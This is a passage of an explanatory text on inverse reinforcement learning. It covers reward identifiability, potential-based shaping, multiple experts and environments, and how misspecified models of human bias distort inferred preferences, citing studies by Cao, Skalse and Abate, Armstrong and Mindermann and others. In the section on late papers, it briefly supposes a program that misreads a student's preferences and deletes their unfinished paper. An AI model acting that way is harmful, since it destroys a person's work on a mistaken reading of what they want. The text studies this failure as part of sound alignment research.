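Objectives in general can stay hidden in the same way as the costs of those two muscles. Suppose the expert never makes a mistake, the observer has unlimited demonstrations from every state, and the behavioural model is correct. The observer then knows the expert's policy exactly. The objective is identifiable if only one reward function fits that policy, but usually many do.

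Even if an expert always takes the best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits its behaviour, and any other reward function that fits will still fit when multiplied by ten or by a millionth. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes an even less informative explanation, which rewards the expert for whatever it does in each state and gives no reward for any other action.

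A method can exclude the zero reward, and the scale of the reward doesn't affect which action is best. Potential-based shaping is a more serious ambiguity because it can change what the expert seems to care about.

### The road to the bakery

A driver reaches a junction where the left road leads to a bakery and the right road to a bank. The trip ends after one stop, and the driver turns left. The driver's reward might be 1 for stopping at the bakery and 0 for anything else, or 1 for turning left and 0 for anything else. Under either reward, the left road earns 1 and the right road earns 0, so the two explain the driver's choice equally well.

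Shaping turns one reward into the other. We can give the bakery a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0, and ignore discounting because the trip is so short. Each step then earns the next state's potential minus the current state's.

| Step | Bakery reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, arrive at the bakery | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Turn right, arrive at the bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
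| Stop at the bakery, end the trip | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stop at the bank, end the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals pay 1 for a left turn and nothing for the stop at the bakery.

Suppose the town swaps the roads, so that the left one leads to the bank and the right one to the bakery. A driver who wants the bakery now turns right, while a driver who likes left turns ends up at the bank. Before the swap, turning left and entering the bakery always happened together, so no amount of watching could show which one was rewarded. This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping is safe in every environment, because the shaped reward is given for entering the bakery, and a driver following it would still go there after the swap.

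### What an expert's frequencies add

An expert that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more about its objective than one that always takes the best. A soft-optimal expert gets a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for varying its choices, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Maximum causal entropy methods assume this kind of expert, and Rust's model of a bus superintendent is mathematically the same.

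The frequencies show how strongly the expert prefers one action to another. Under a reward of zero, the expert would take all actions equally often, so unequal frequencies rule that reward out. If the observer knows λ, the frequencies also determine the scale of the reward. For example, with λ = 1, a driver who turns left 73 per cent of the time values the left road 1 unit more than the right.

The ambiguity from shaping remains. If b is the value of the bakery and l the value of a left turn, the driver's behaviour shows only that b + l = 1. The bakery could be worth 1 or 0.5, or even −3 if the driver dislikes bakeries but values a left turn at 4.

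Cao and colleagues prove that this is all the ambiguity there is for a soft-optimal expert in one environment, when the reward depends on the state and the action. Choose any number v(s) for the value of each state s. Exactly one reward function then gives the states those values and also produces the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except v. The two terms containing v are a shaping term with potential −v, averaged over the possible next states. The observer can therefore learn from behaviour how much better one action is than another, counting everything that follows, but not how much of that advantage comes now and how much later.

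Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The eight-state vacuum robot has four actions, so its reward function has 32 numbers. Its policy provides only 24 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves eight unknowns, one for each state. One of them doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

Economists had already found that behaviour alone does not determine the payoffs behind it. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) traces this finding to work by Rust in 1994 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. In a model with X states, an economist needs X independent assumptions to determine the payoffs from the data.

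### Assuming part of the answer

The traditional way to supply those assumptions is to fix the reward of one action in every state. The formula then gives one equation per state, which is enough to find every v(s), and these values determine all the other rewards. Economists often set the known reward to zero, reasoning that doing nothing earns no reward.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues use a simulated firm to show how badly inferring an objective from behaviour can go wrong. In each period, the firm decides whether to be in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost in each period it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. The table gives the true numbers and the numbers an economist would infer from perfect data under two common assumptions.

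| | True | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value on leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Net profit when demand is high | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

All three columns produce the same behaviour, even though in the middle one the firm is paid to enter. Each wrong column adds shaping to the true one, with a potential of 10 or −110 for being in the market and a discount factor of 0.95. More data of the same kind can't reveal the error, and data on actual entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare.

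Market prices can sometimes provide the missing values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used farmland resale prices to measure v, since a field should sell for about what its future use is worth. This let them test and reject an earlier study's assumption that keeping land out of crops has no cost or benefit of its own.

Another assumption is that rewards depend only on the state. This rules out a reward for turning left, so the driver must prefer the bakery to the bank. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The bakery and the bank are linked, but the junction isn't linked to either, so an observer can't determine the junction's own reward. If the driver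 could also wait there, the junction would be linked to both.

Observed behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state, because many policies don't fit any such reward. The assumption is reasonable when only results matter, but it fails for the robot on its line, which is penalised for its movements as well as its errors, and for any driver who cares about fuel.

A deadline can also help an observer identify the reward. Suppose the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. An expert with one step left weighs only the immediate reward and that final worth, while an expert with more steps left also weighs what comes in between. The observer can compare their choices to separate present rewards from future ones. A deadline of d + 1 steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if nothing happens by chance, the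 expert can stay in the starting state, and every other state is at most d steps from it. The observer needs many runs, however, because each run shows only one choice at each distance from the deadline.

### A second expert or a second town

Shaping hides whether a driver is rewarded for reaching a bakery or for turning left only for a given discount factor and map, so changing either one can reveal the difference. If the driver discounts by 0.9 per step, a bakery worth 1 has the same effect as a left turn worth 0.9. With the same rewards, a less patient driver with a discount factor of 0.5 would turn left 62 per cent of the time for the bakery and 71 per cent for the left turn.

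In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) consider two experts who share a reward and an environment but have different discount factors, which measure patience. They prove that observing both experts identifies a general reward under exactly the condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one expert. Applying this result to people requires two people with identical rewards and different, known degrees of patience. Such pairs are probably hard to find, and economists usually assume a discount factor because estimating one is difficult.

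Changing the map is more practical, since one person can drive in two towns. In the original town, turning left is worth b + l more than turning right. After the swap, turning right is worth b − l more than turning left. If the driver now turns right 62 per cent of the time, b − l is 0.5. Since b + l is 1, the bakery is worth 0.75 and a left turn 0.25. If the driver instead always took the best road, their choice in the second town would reveal only whether b is larger than l.

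Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they are different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of shaping. The environments are too similar if one potential in the first and another in the second can change the true reward into the same wrong one. Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the transition probabilities of both environments in a matrix and checks that its rank (the number of independent equations) is one less than twice the number of states. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

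Two environments can pass the test and still give an imprecise estimate if they are nearly alike. Suppose the second town has the same roads as the first, but bad signs send travellers on each road to the other destination one time in ten. Left then beats right by 0.8b + l, which differs from the first town's result by only 0.2b. To find b, the observer divides that difference by 0.2, which multiplies any error in it by five.

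An observer cannot identify some rewards, however many environments they try. Suppose the driver enjoys sunny days. Nothing the driver does affects the weather, so this enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every policy and never influences a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the full reward when part of the state changes regardless of what the experts do. Wind, share prices and customer demand are common examples.

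Knowing which features the reward depends on can remove even this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm whose productivity rises and falls regardless of what the firm does. Observing behaviour in two environments wasn't enough to identify an arbitrary reward function over the model's 400 states. But when the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the same observations were enough to determine all three weights exactly. This result depends on the list of features being complete.

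All these results assume that the expert knows each environment, is soft-optimal in it, and has the same rewards throughout. A driver who turns left in the second town out of habit would look like someone who enjoys left turns. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the idealised model, although their results also hold for a wider family of bonuses for varied choices.

### Choosing where to watch

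A learner that can choose where the expert demonstrates can pick environments where the expert's behaviour will reveal more about the reward. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that well-chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant, even if the expert always takes the best action. But demonstrations take effort to collect, and an environment similar to earlier ones adds little information.

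Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing environments so that the learner needs as few demonstrations as possible. In a warm-up phase, the learner watches the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and would affect behaviour in at least one of the available environments. After the warm-up, the bound on the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, though the length of the warm-up does. In a new environment, a further loss can remain if behaviour there depends on something that none of the available environments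 reveals.

They tested the method with simulated experts in random environments of 20 states. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then acted in 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst shortfall in return, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of environments differed substantially. In the "unevenly different" sets, some environments were similar to one another and others were unlike the rest.

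| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier method of choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse here than copying the expert's actions, even though learning a reward is supposed to help in new situations. In the sets of evenly different environments, most of the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered more when some environments were redundant. In a test with 100 small mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100.

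The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. The version that skipped the warm-up did best, although the guarantees don't cover it. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the learner knew how variable the expert's choices were, so the method may help less with human demonstrators.

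### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

Inverse methods usually infer what an expert wants on the assumption that the expert knows how the world works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer can see the agent's rewards but not its beliefs about cause and effect, and examine what the agent's behaviour in one setting implies about its choices in another.

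In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and earns reward for good outcomes. It has learned the true effects of both treatments on ordinary patients, of whom 40 per cent have healthy blood pressure. All of that 40 per cent do well under treatment 1, and half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients, do well under treatment 0. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that keeps everyone's blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond with healthy blood pressure, so the AI could believe that none of them would do well or that all would.

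The AI's expected success rate is therefore between 40 and 100 per cent for treatment 1, and between 20 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90 per cent of ordinary patients had healthy blood pressure, each range would be 10 points wide, and a 20-point difference between their lower ends would be enough to rule out the treatment with the lower range. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this test is exact, meaning that whenever it doesn't rule out an action, some set of beliefs fits everything the observer has seen and makes that action the best one.

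### Predictions that don't need the true reward

Someone who only wants to reproduce a soft-optimal expert's behaviour in the same environment can use any reward function that fits, because all such functions lead to the same policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish imitation from learning what a person wants, and only the second requires the inferred preferences to be the true ones.

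Some predictions about changed conditions are also safe. All the reward functions that fit a soft-optimal expert differ only by shaping, so a prediction holds if they still differ only by shaping after the change. Adding a known amount to some of the rewards meets this test, because it adds the same amount to every candidate function. Removing an action also meets it, provided the remaining actions work as before. Changing where actions lead usually fails, as in the swapped-roads example. Changing one reward by a percentage usually fails too, because it scales part of the shaping and leaves the rest unchanged.

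Kalouptsidi and colleagues show this with two subsidies for their simulated firm. One cuts the cost of entering the market by 0.9, and the other cuts it by 10 per cent. The true cost is 9, so both subsidies are worth the same amount. The table gives the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

| | True | Assuming no scrap value | Assuming no fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
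| No subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Cut of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Cut of 10 per cent | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The wrong models perfectly predict the effect of a fixed cut in the cost of entering, but not the effect of a percentage cut. When scrap value is assumed to be zero, the inferred cost of entering is negative, so reducing its size by 10 per cent makes entry less attractive.

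The farmland study found the same split with real data. The model with the rejected assumption and the model based on resale prices gave the same prediction of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. Their predictions for a tax on fertiliser were different, and could even differ on whether it would increase or reduce planting. Rust's bus study has this weakness too. Rust predicted how often the company would replace engines if replacement became more expensive. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, the data don't determine the effect of a percentage increase in that cost without further assumptions, such as Rust's that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage.

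Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether a reward learned in some environments will work in a given new one. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, the full reward is never identifiable, but observing experts in four different winds was enough to learn how to act optimally in any other wind.

A model can predict behaviour correctly and still misestimate how much someone gains. If a policy doubled all the simulated firm's payoffs, the three models would still predict the same behaviour. But for a firm already in the market, the model with no scrap value would understate the gain by 10, and the model with no fixed cost would overstate it by 110.

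## What if the expert makes mistakes?

The usual behavioural models assume that the expert makes no mistakes or only random ones. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, but systematic ones don't, because the expert makes them in the same direction every time. If the behavioural model doesn't account for a systematic mistake, the observer can explain it only by adjusting the reward function, which treats the mistake as something the expert wanted.

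### A motor that seems twice as strong as it is

Suppose an expert steering the robot back to its line gives error and correction equal weight, so q/r = 1. The best rule then removes 62 per cent of the error at each step. But this expert believes the motor is twice as strong as it is, and so expects a command u to move the robot by 2u.

The expert believes that any movement takes half the command it really takes, and therefore incurs a quarter of the real squared penalty. This is equivalent to the original problem with q/r = 4, whose best rule removes 0.828 of the error in one step. The expert therefore commands half of that movement, u = −0.414x, and expects the motor to double it. The motor doesn't, so from 10 centimetres out, the error after one step is 5.9 centimetres instead of the 1.7 the expert expects.

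An observer who knows the motor's true strength, and assumes that the expert knows it too, puts K = 0.414 into the formula for the weights:

q/r = K²/(1 − K) = 0.29

The observer concludes that the expert cares less than a third as much about error, relative to effort, as the expert really does. More demonstrations only make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. The mistake also carries over to other machines. For a robot whose motor really is twice as strong, the inferred weights give a controller that removes 64 per cent of the error per step, while the expert's own weights give one that removes 83 per cent.

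A real expert would probably notice the shortfall and push harder. Many false beliefs last longer because nothing corrects them so quickly.

### Late papers and tempting detours

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes that the student plans well might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Allowing for random error doesn't help much. Random error is as likely to make people overestimate the time a task needs as underestimate it, so the observer can't tell which way to correct.

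People also discount the future inconsistently. Most would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, some take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. A fixed discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it, usually by dividing a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 0.2 per day, the $100 and the $110 are worth 14.3 and 15.3 at the start, but 100 and 91.7 after 30 days.

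Shah and colleagues simulated two hyperbolic discounters walking towards a large reward with a smaller one near the route. The naive walker doesn't foresee the temptation and stops at the smaller reward, while the sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it. Although both set out wanting the large reward, an observer who assumes ordinary discounting would probably infer that the naive walker prefers the small reward and that the sophisticated one dislikes it or enjoys danger.

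An observer can instead build the bias into the behavioural model. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to do this, estimating people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. But the observer has to pick the right bias. If a program attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys writing at night for its own sake. Shah and colleagues imagine such a program deleting the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

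False beliefs about chance distort the inference in the same way as false beliefs about a motor. Suppose someone can stop at a safe spot worth 1 point or go on to a goal, which they have an even chance of reaching. If they think the chance is 90 per cent, they will go on as long as the goal is worth more than 1.1 points. An observer who assumes the person knows the true odds will infer that the goal is worth more than 2 points to them.

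Real people make such errors even in simple games. For *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had 10 people play Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places. The players tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed the players were good pilots and inferred the pad's position from their flights would tend to place it too near the middle.

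### Options the expert never saw

An observer also has to make assumptions about what else the expert could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shop that sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

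Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each, in grids where a person walks to a goal past patches of lava. The loss in the table is the drop in true return compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. A negative loss means the mistaken robot happened to do better.

| The robot's error about the options | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
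|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's options with the ones the robot assumes turns a case of one class into a case of the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses cancel on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set and both directions of error are equally likely.

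The last row is different because the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose roadworks leave a driver with two routes, taking 50 and 60 minutes, and the driver takes the faster one. A robot that doesn't know about the roadworks or the 60-minute route assumes the driver could have chosen routes of 20, 30 or 50 minutes. Because the driver seems to have picked the slowest, the robot infers that the driver likes long journeys.

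Such disasters were rare in the simulations. The median loss was zero in every class, and a single case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of the average in the last row. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, since it is then less likely to mistake the best of a bad set for the worst of a good one. However, they chose most of the option sets at random, and people's blind spots are not random. In one test with a more realistic blind spot, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that path, and lost 0.67 as a result.

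### Which mistakes each model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out how far an expert can depart from each of the common models before the observer draws wrong conclusions, even with unlimited data. The weaker of its two standards for a correct conclusion requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

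| Model the observer assumes | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description known | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

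The temperature sets how random a Boltzmann-rational expert is. Getting it wrong is harmless because the error multiplies every inferred difference in value by the same number.

The difference between the two standards matters when circumstances change. Suppose a driver's three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0. The driver takes the best route on 60 per cent of trips, the worst on 30 per cent out of habit, and the middle one on 10 per cent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers which route is best, but ranks the worst above the middle one. This mistake does no harm while the best route is open, but if that route closes, a system that follows the observer's ranking will choose the worst route.

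The Boltzmann model allows for a lot of carelessness in experts, but many of the biases above fall outside what it allows. The expert with the overrated motor always removes 41 per cent of the error and never the ideal 62 per cent, so the best action isn't the likeliest. Even an expert who fits the maximum entropy model can fall outside the Boltzmann model, because such an expert values variety and may favour an action that keeps more choices open over the one with the highest return.

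None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not necessarily give a nearly correct reward function. They had presumed a year earlier that it would.

### How much harm can a small error do?

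This problem arises because potential-based shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. Suppose a traveller could stop at a shop on the way home but doesn't. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 might explain this by a gain of 94 points for reaching the shop and a loss of 100 for the step after it, which makes the stop worth 94 − 0.95 × 100 = −1. If the traveller's discount factor is really 0.9, the same rewards make the stop worth 94 − 0.9 × 100 = 4. A system that combined the inferred rewards with the right discount factor would therefore go to the shop.

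Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't remove the problem. If they are 0.95 and 0.949, a gain of 1,899 and a loss of 2,000 together cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate measure the gap between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that the gap can reach about 0.5, which is typical of unrelated reward functions, however small the error in the discount factor. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and for any behavioural model that shaping leaves unchanged.

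A small error about where actions lead can do as much damage. In a version of their example, a robot that tries to move right on a slippery floor is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions give the opposite reward for the reverse of each movement, no behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where the robot goes exactly where it aims, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

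Even a slight error in the observed frequencies can reverse the preference someone seems to have. For example, recording that they turn left 50.1 per cent of the time instead of 49.9 makes them seem to prefer left rather than right. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't fix this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

These are worst cases. A method that favours small rewards would rule out the strange explanation of the traveller's behaviour, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the trouble. But the restricted set must still include the true reward function, which may itself involve large amounts that nearly cancel, as when someone pays for a degree now to earn more later.

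Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a negative result. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is an expert who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads the observer to infer badly wrong reward weights. This expert is oddly drawn to the exact actions in the data. For example, an observer who sees someone set a dial to 0.73 might use the assumed model to infer that the person likes high settings, when they actually like low ones but have a quirk about that precise number. Because the quirk affects such a narrow range, the model is almost right about the person's behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

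They then give conditions that rule it out. Let θ be the true reward weights and θ̂ the weights the observer infers. Their result bounds the average squared error:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the expert's real ones, averaged over the situations the expert meets. As the behavioural model improves, D shrinks and so does the bound. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the weights change. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. The result also requires a single best-fitting set of weights.

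The condition on c can greatly weaken the guarantee. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the curvature is the product of the two probabilities. If the odds never get more lopsided than 90 to 10, c is 0.09 and the factor 2/c is about 22. If they can reach 99 to 1, the factor is about 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for experts who almost always choose the same option.

Hong and colleagues also bound D itself for two biases. If the expert is more short-sighted than the observer assumes, D is at most

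2AR|γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)]

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ̂ and γ are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this gives 400. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time and one that does so 1 per cent of the time have a divergence of only about 4.5. The bound therefore shows that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but says almost nothing about its size at ordinary values.

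The experiments are more reassuring than the constants. In three small grids and in Lunar Lander, small simulated biases produced small errors in the inferred reward. For the human players, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the estimate of the landing pad's position kept improving. This tests one way of improving the model, which was certain to end at the right answer.

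Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward weights is a poor measure of error. Multiplying a reward function by 100 produces one that is far from the original but expresses the same preferences, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but express opposite preferences. They also point out that the data are seldom enough to identify a single reward function. Both objections have less force when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, because reward shaping can't make one position equivalent to another. The optimistic results apply best when the observer already knows the form of the objective and has to learn only one or two numbers.

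### When a bias helps

If an observer knows an expert's bias, it can be easier to infer what the expert wants than if the expert were perfect. In a simulation in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they value speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if they value speed a little, but goes off the road to overtake if they value it a lot.

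| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the observer gives the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25 per cent is what the observer would get by ignoring the driver altogether. (The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the paper's log loss.)

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random environments. All but one of the biases they simulated helped the observer at some strength. The exception was a version of loss aversion, in which losses count for more than equal gains.

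The advantage depends on using the right behavioural model. When the observer treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had seen no demonstrations. But a rough idea of the bias was often enough. An observer that knew the person was short-sighted, but assumed the wrong degree or even the wrong kind of short-sightedness, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

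All the people in these experiments were simulated, because a researcher has to know the true reward function to check an inferred one. With real people, the researcher could only ask them or infer it from their behaviour. Both methods depend on assumptions about people's biases, which is a problem for the whole subject.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Since people have so many biases, it would be convenient to learn both their biases and their preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour can't determine both. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R and p from it.

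Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. The driver who turns left towards the bakery may want bread and drive sensibly, but three odd pairs of planner and reward function fit the turn just as well.

| Planner | Reward function | What the driver would be like |
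|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Indifferent to everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly self-defeating |

A fourth possibility is more troubling. It reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and replaces the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel, so a driver who hates bread behaves the same as one who likes it.

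Watching the driver in a second town can help when the driver is a perfect expert, but it doesn't help here, because the planner can be as strange in the second town as in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a system adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They argue that the odd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

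Suppose the shortest program for the sensible planner and reward function is a million bits long. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for the driver's policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three odd pairs, for example by rewarding whatever the policy does. If the two instructions together take 200 bits, each odd pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning applies to any explanation of the policy, including the simplest one, so the odd pairs are within 200 bits of the minimum. The reversed explanation needs only the sensible pair's program and instructions to change the two signs.

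The argument has parts of different strength:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given some planner | Proved |
| The three odd pairs and the reversed pair fit the behaviour | Proved |
| The odd pairs are among the simplest that fit | Proved for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short |
| The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one | Proved for the same languages |
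| Reasonable languages are like this | Argued informally |
| The sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones | Conjectured |

Some condition on the language is necessary, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and all others are enormously long. Ordinary languages can express the extra instructions briefly, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

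In support of the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about human biases. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people offered to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such differences. It would also depend on judgements about what counts as rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

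"About as simple" still allows small differences in complexity. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so a difference of 10 bits changes the odds about a thousandfold. Simplicity could therefore favour either the true reward function or its reverse. The argument gives the true one no advantage, since a program that maximises a reward needn't be any shorter than one that minimises a cost.

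### Assumptions that rule out the odd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting sensibly. An observer who assumes that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want can reject the explanation that the driver hates bread.

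Assuming the expert is competent does not rule out some odd explanations of their behaviour. A driver whose only reward is for doing whatever they do is perfectly rational, so no assumption about competence can rule out this explanation. Ruling it out requires an assumption about what people care about.

People can also tell an observer what they want. The student can say that the paper was meant to be finished on time. Formally, though, speech is more behaviour, and some planner would make a student who loves missing deadlines say the same words. The student's statement becomes evidence once the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is weaker and easier to accept than a complete theory of human planning, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in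 which people failed to see their own biases.

Shah and colleagues tested how far a few assumptions can go. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and represented the planner by a neural network. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, and training can adjust both the network and the reward function to match the person's behaviour. They tried two ways of getting past the theorem:

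- The first assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards on some tasks. The network learns the person's planning habits from those tasks, and the method then infers the unknown rewards on the others.
- The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It keeps the network near optimal planning while learning the habits and the rewards together.

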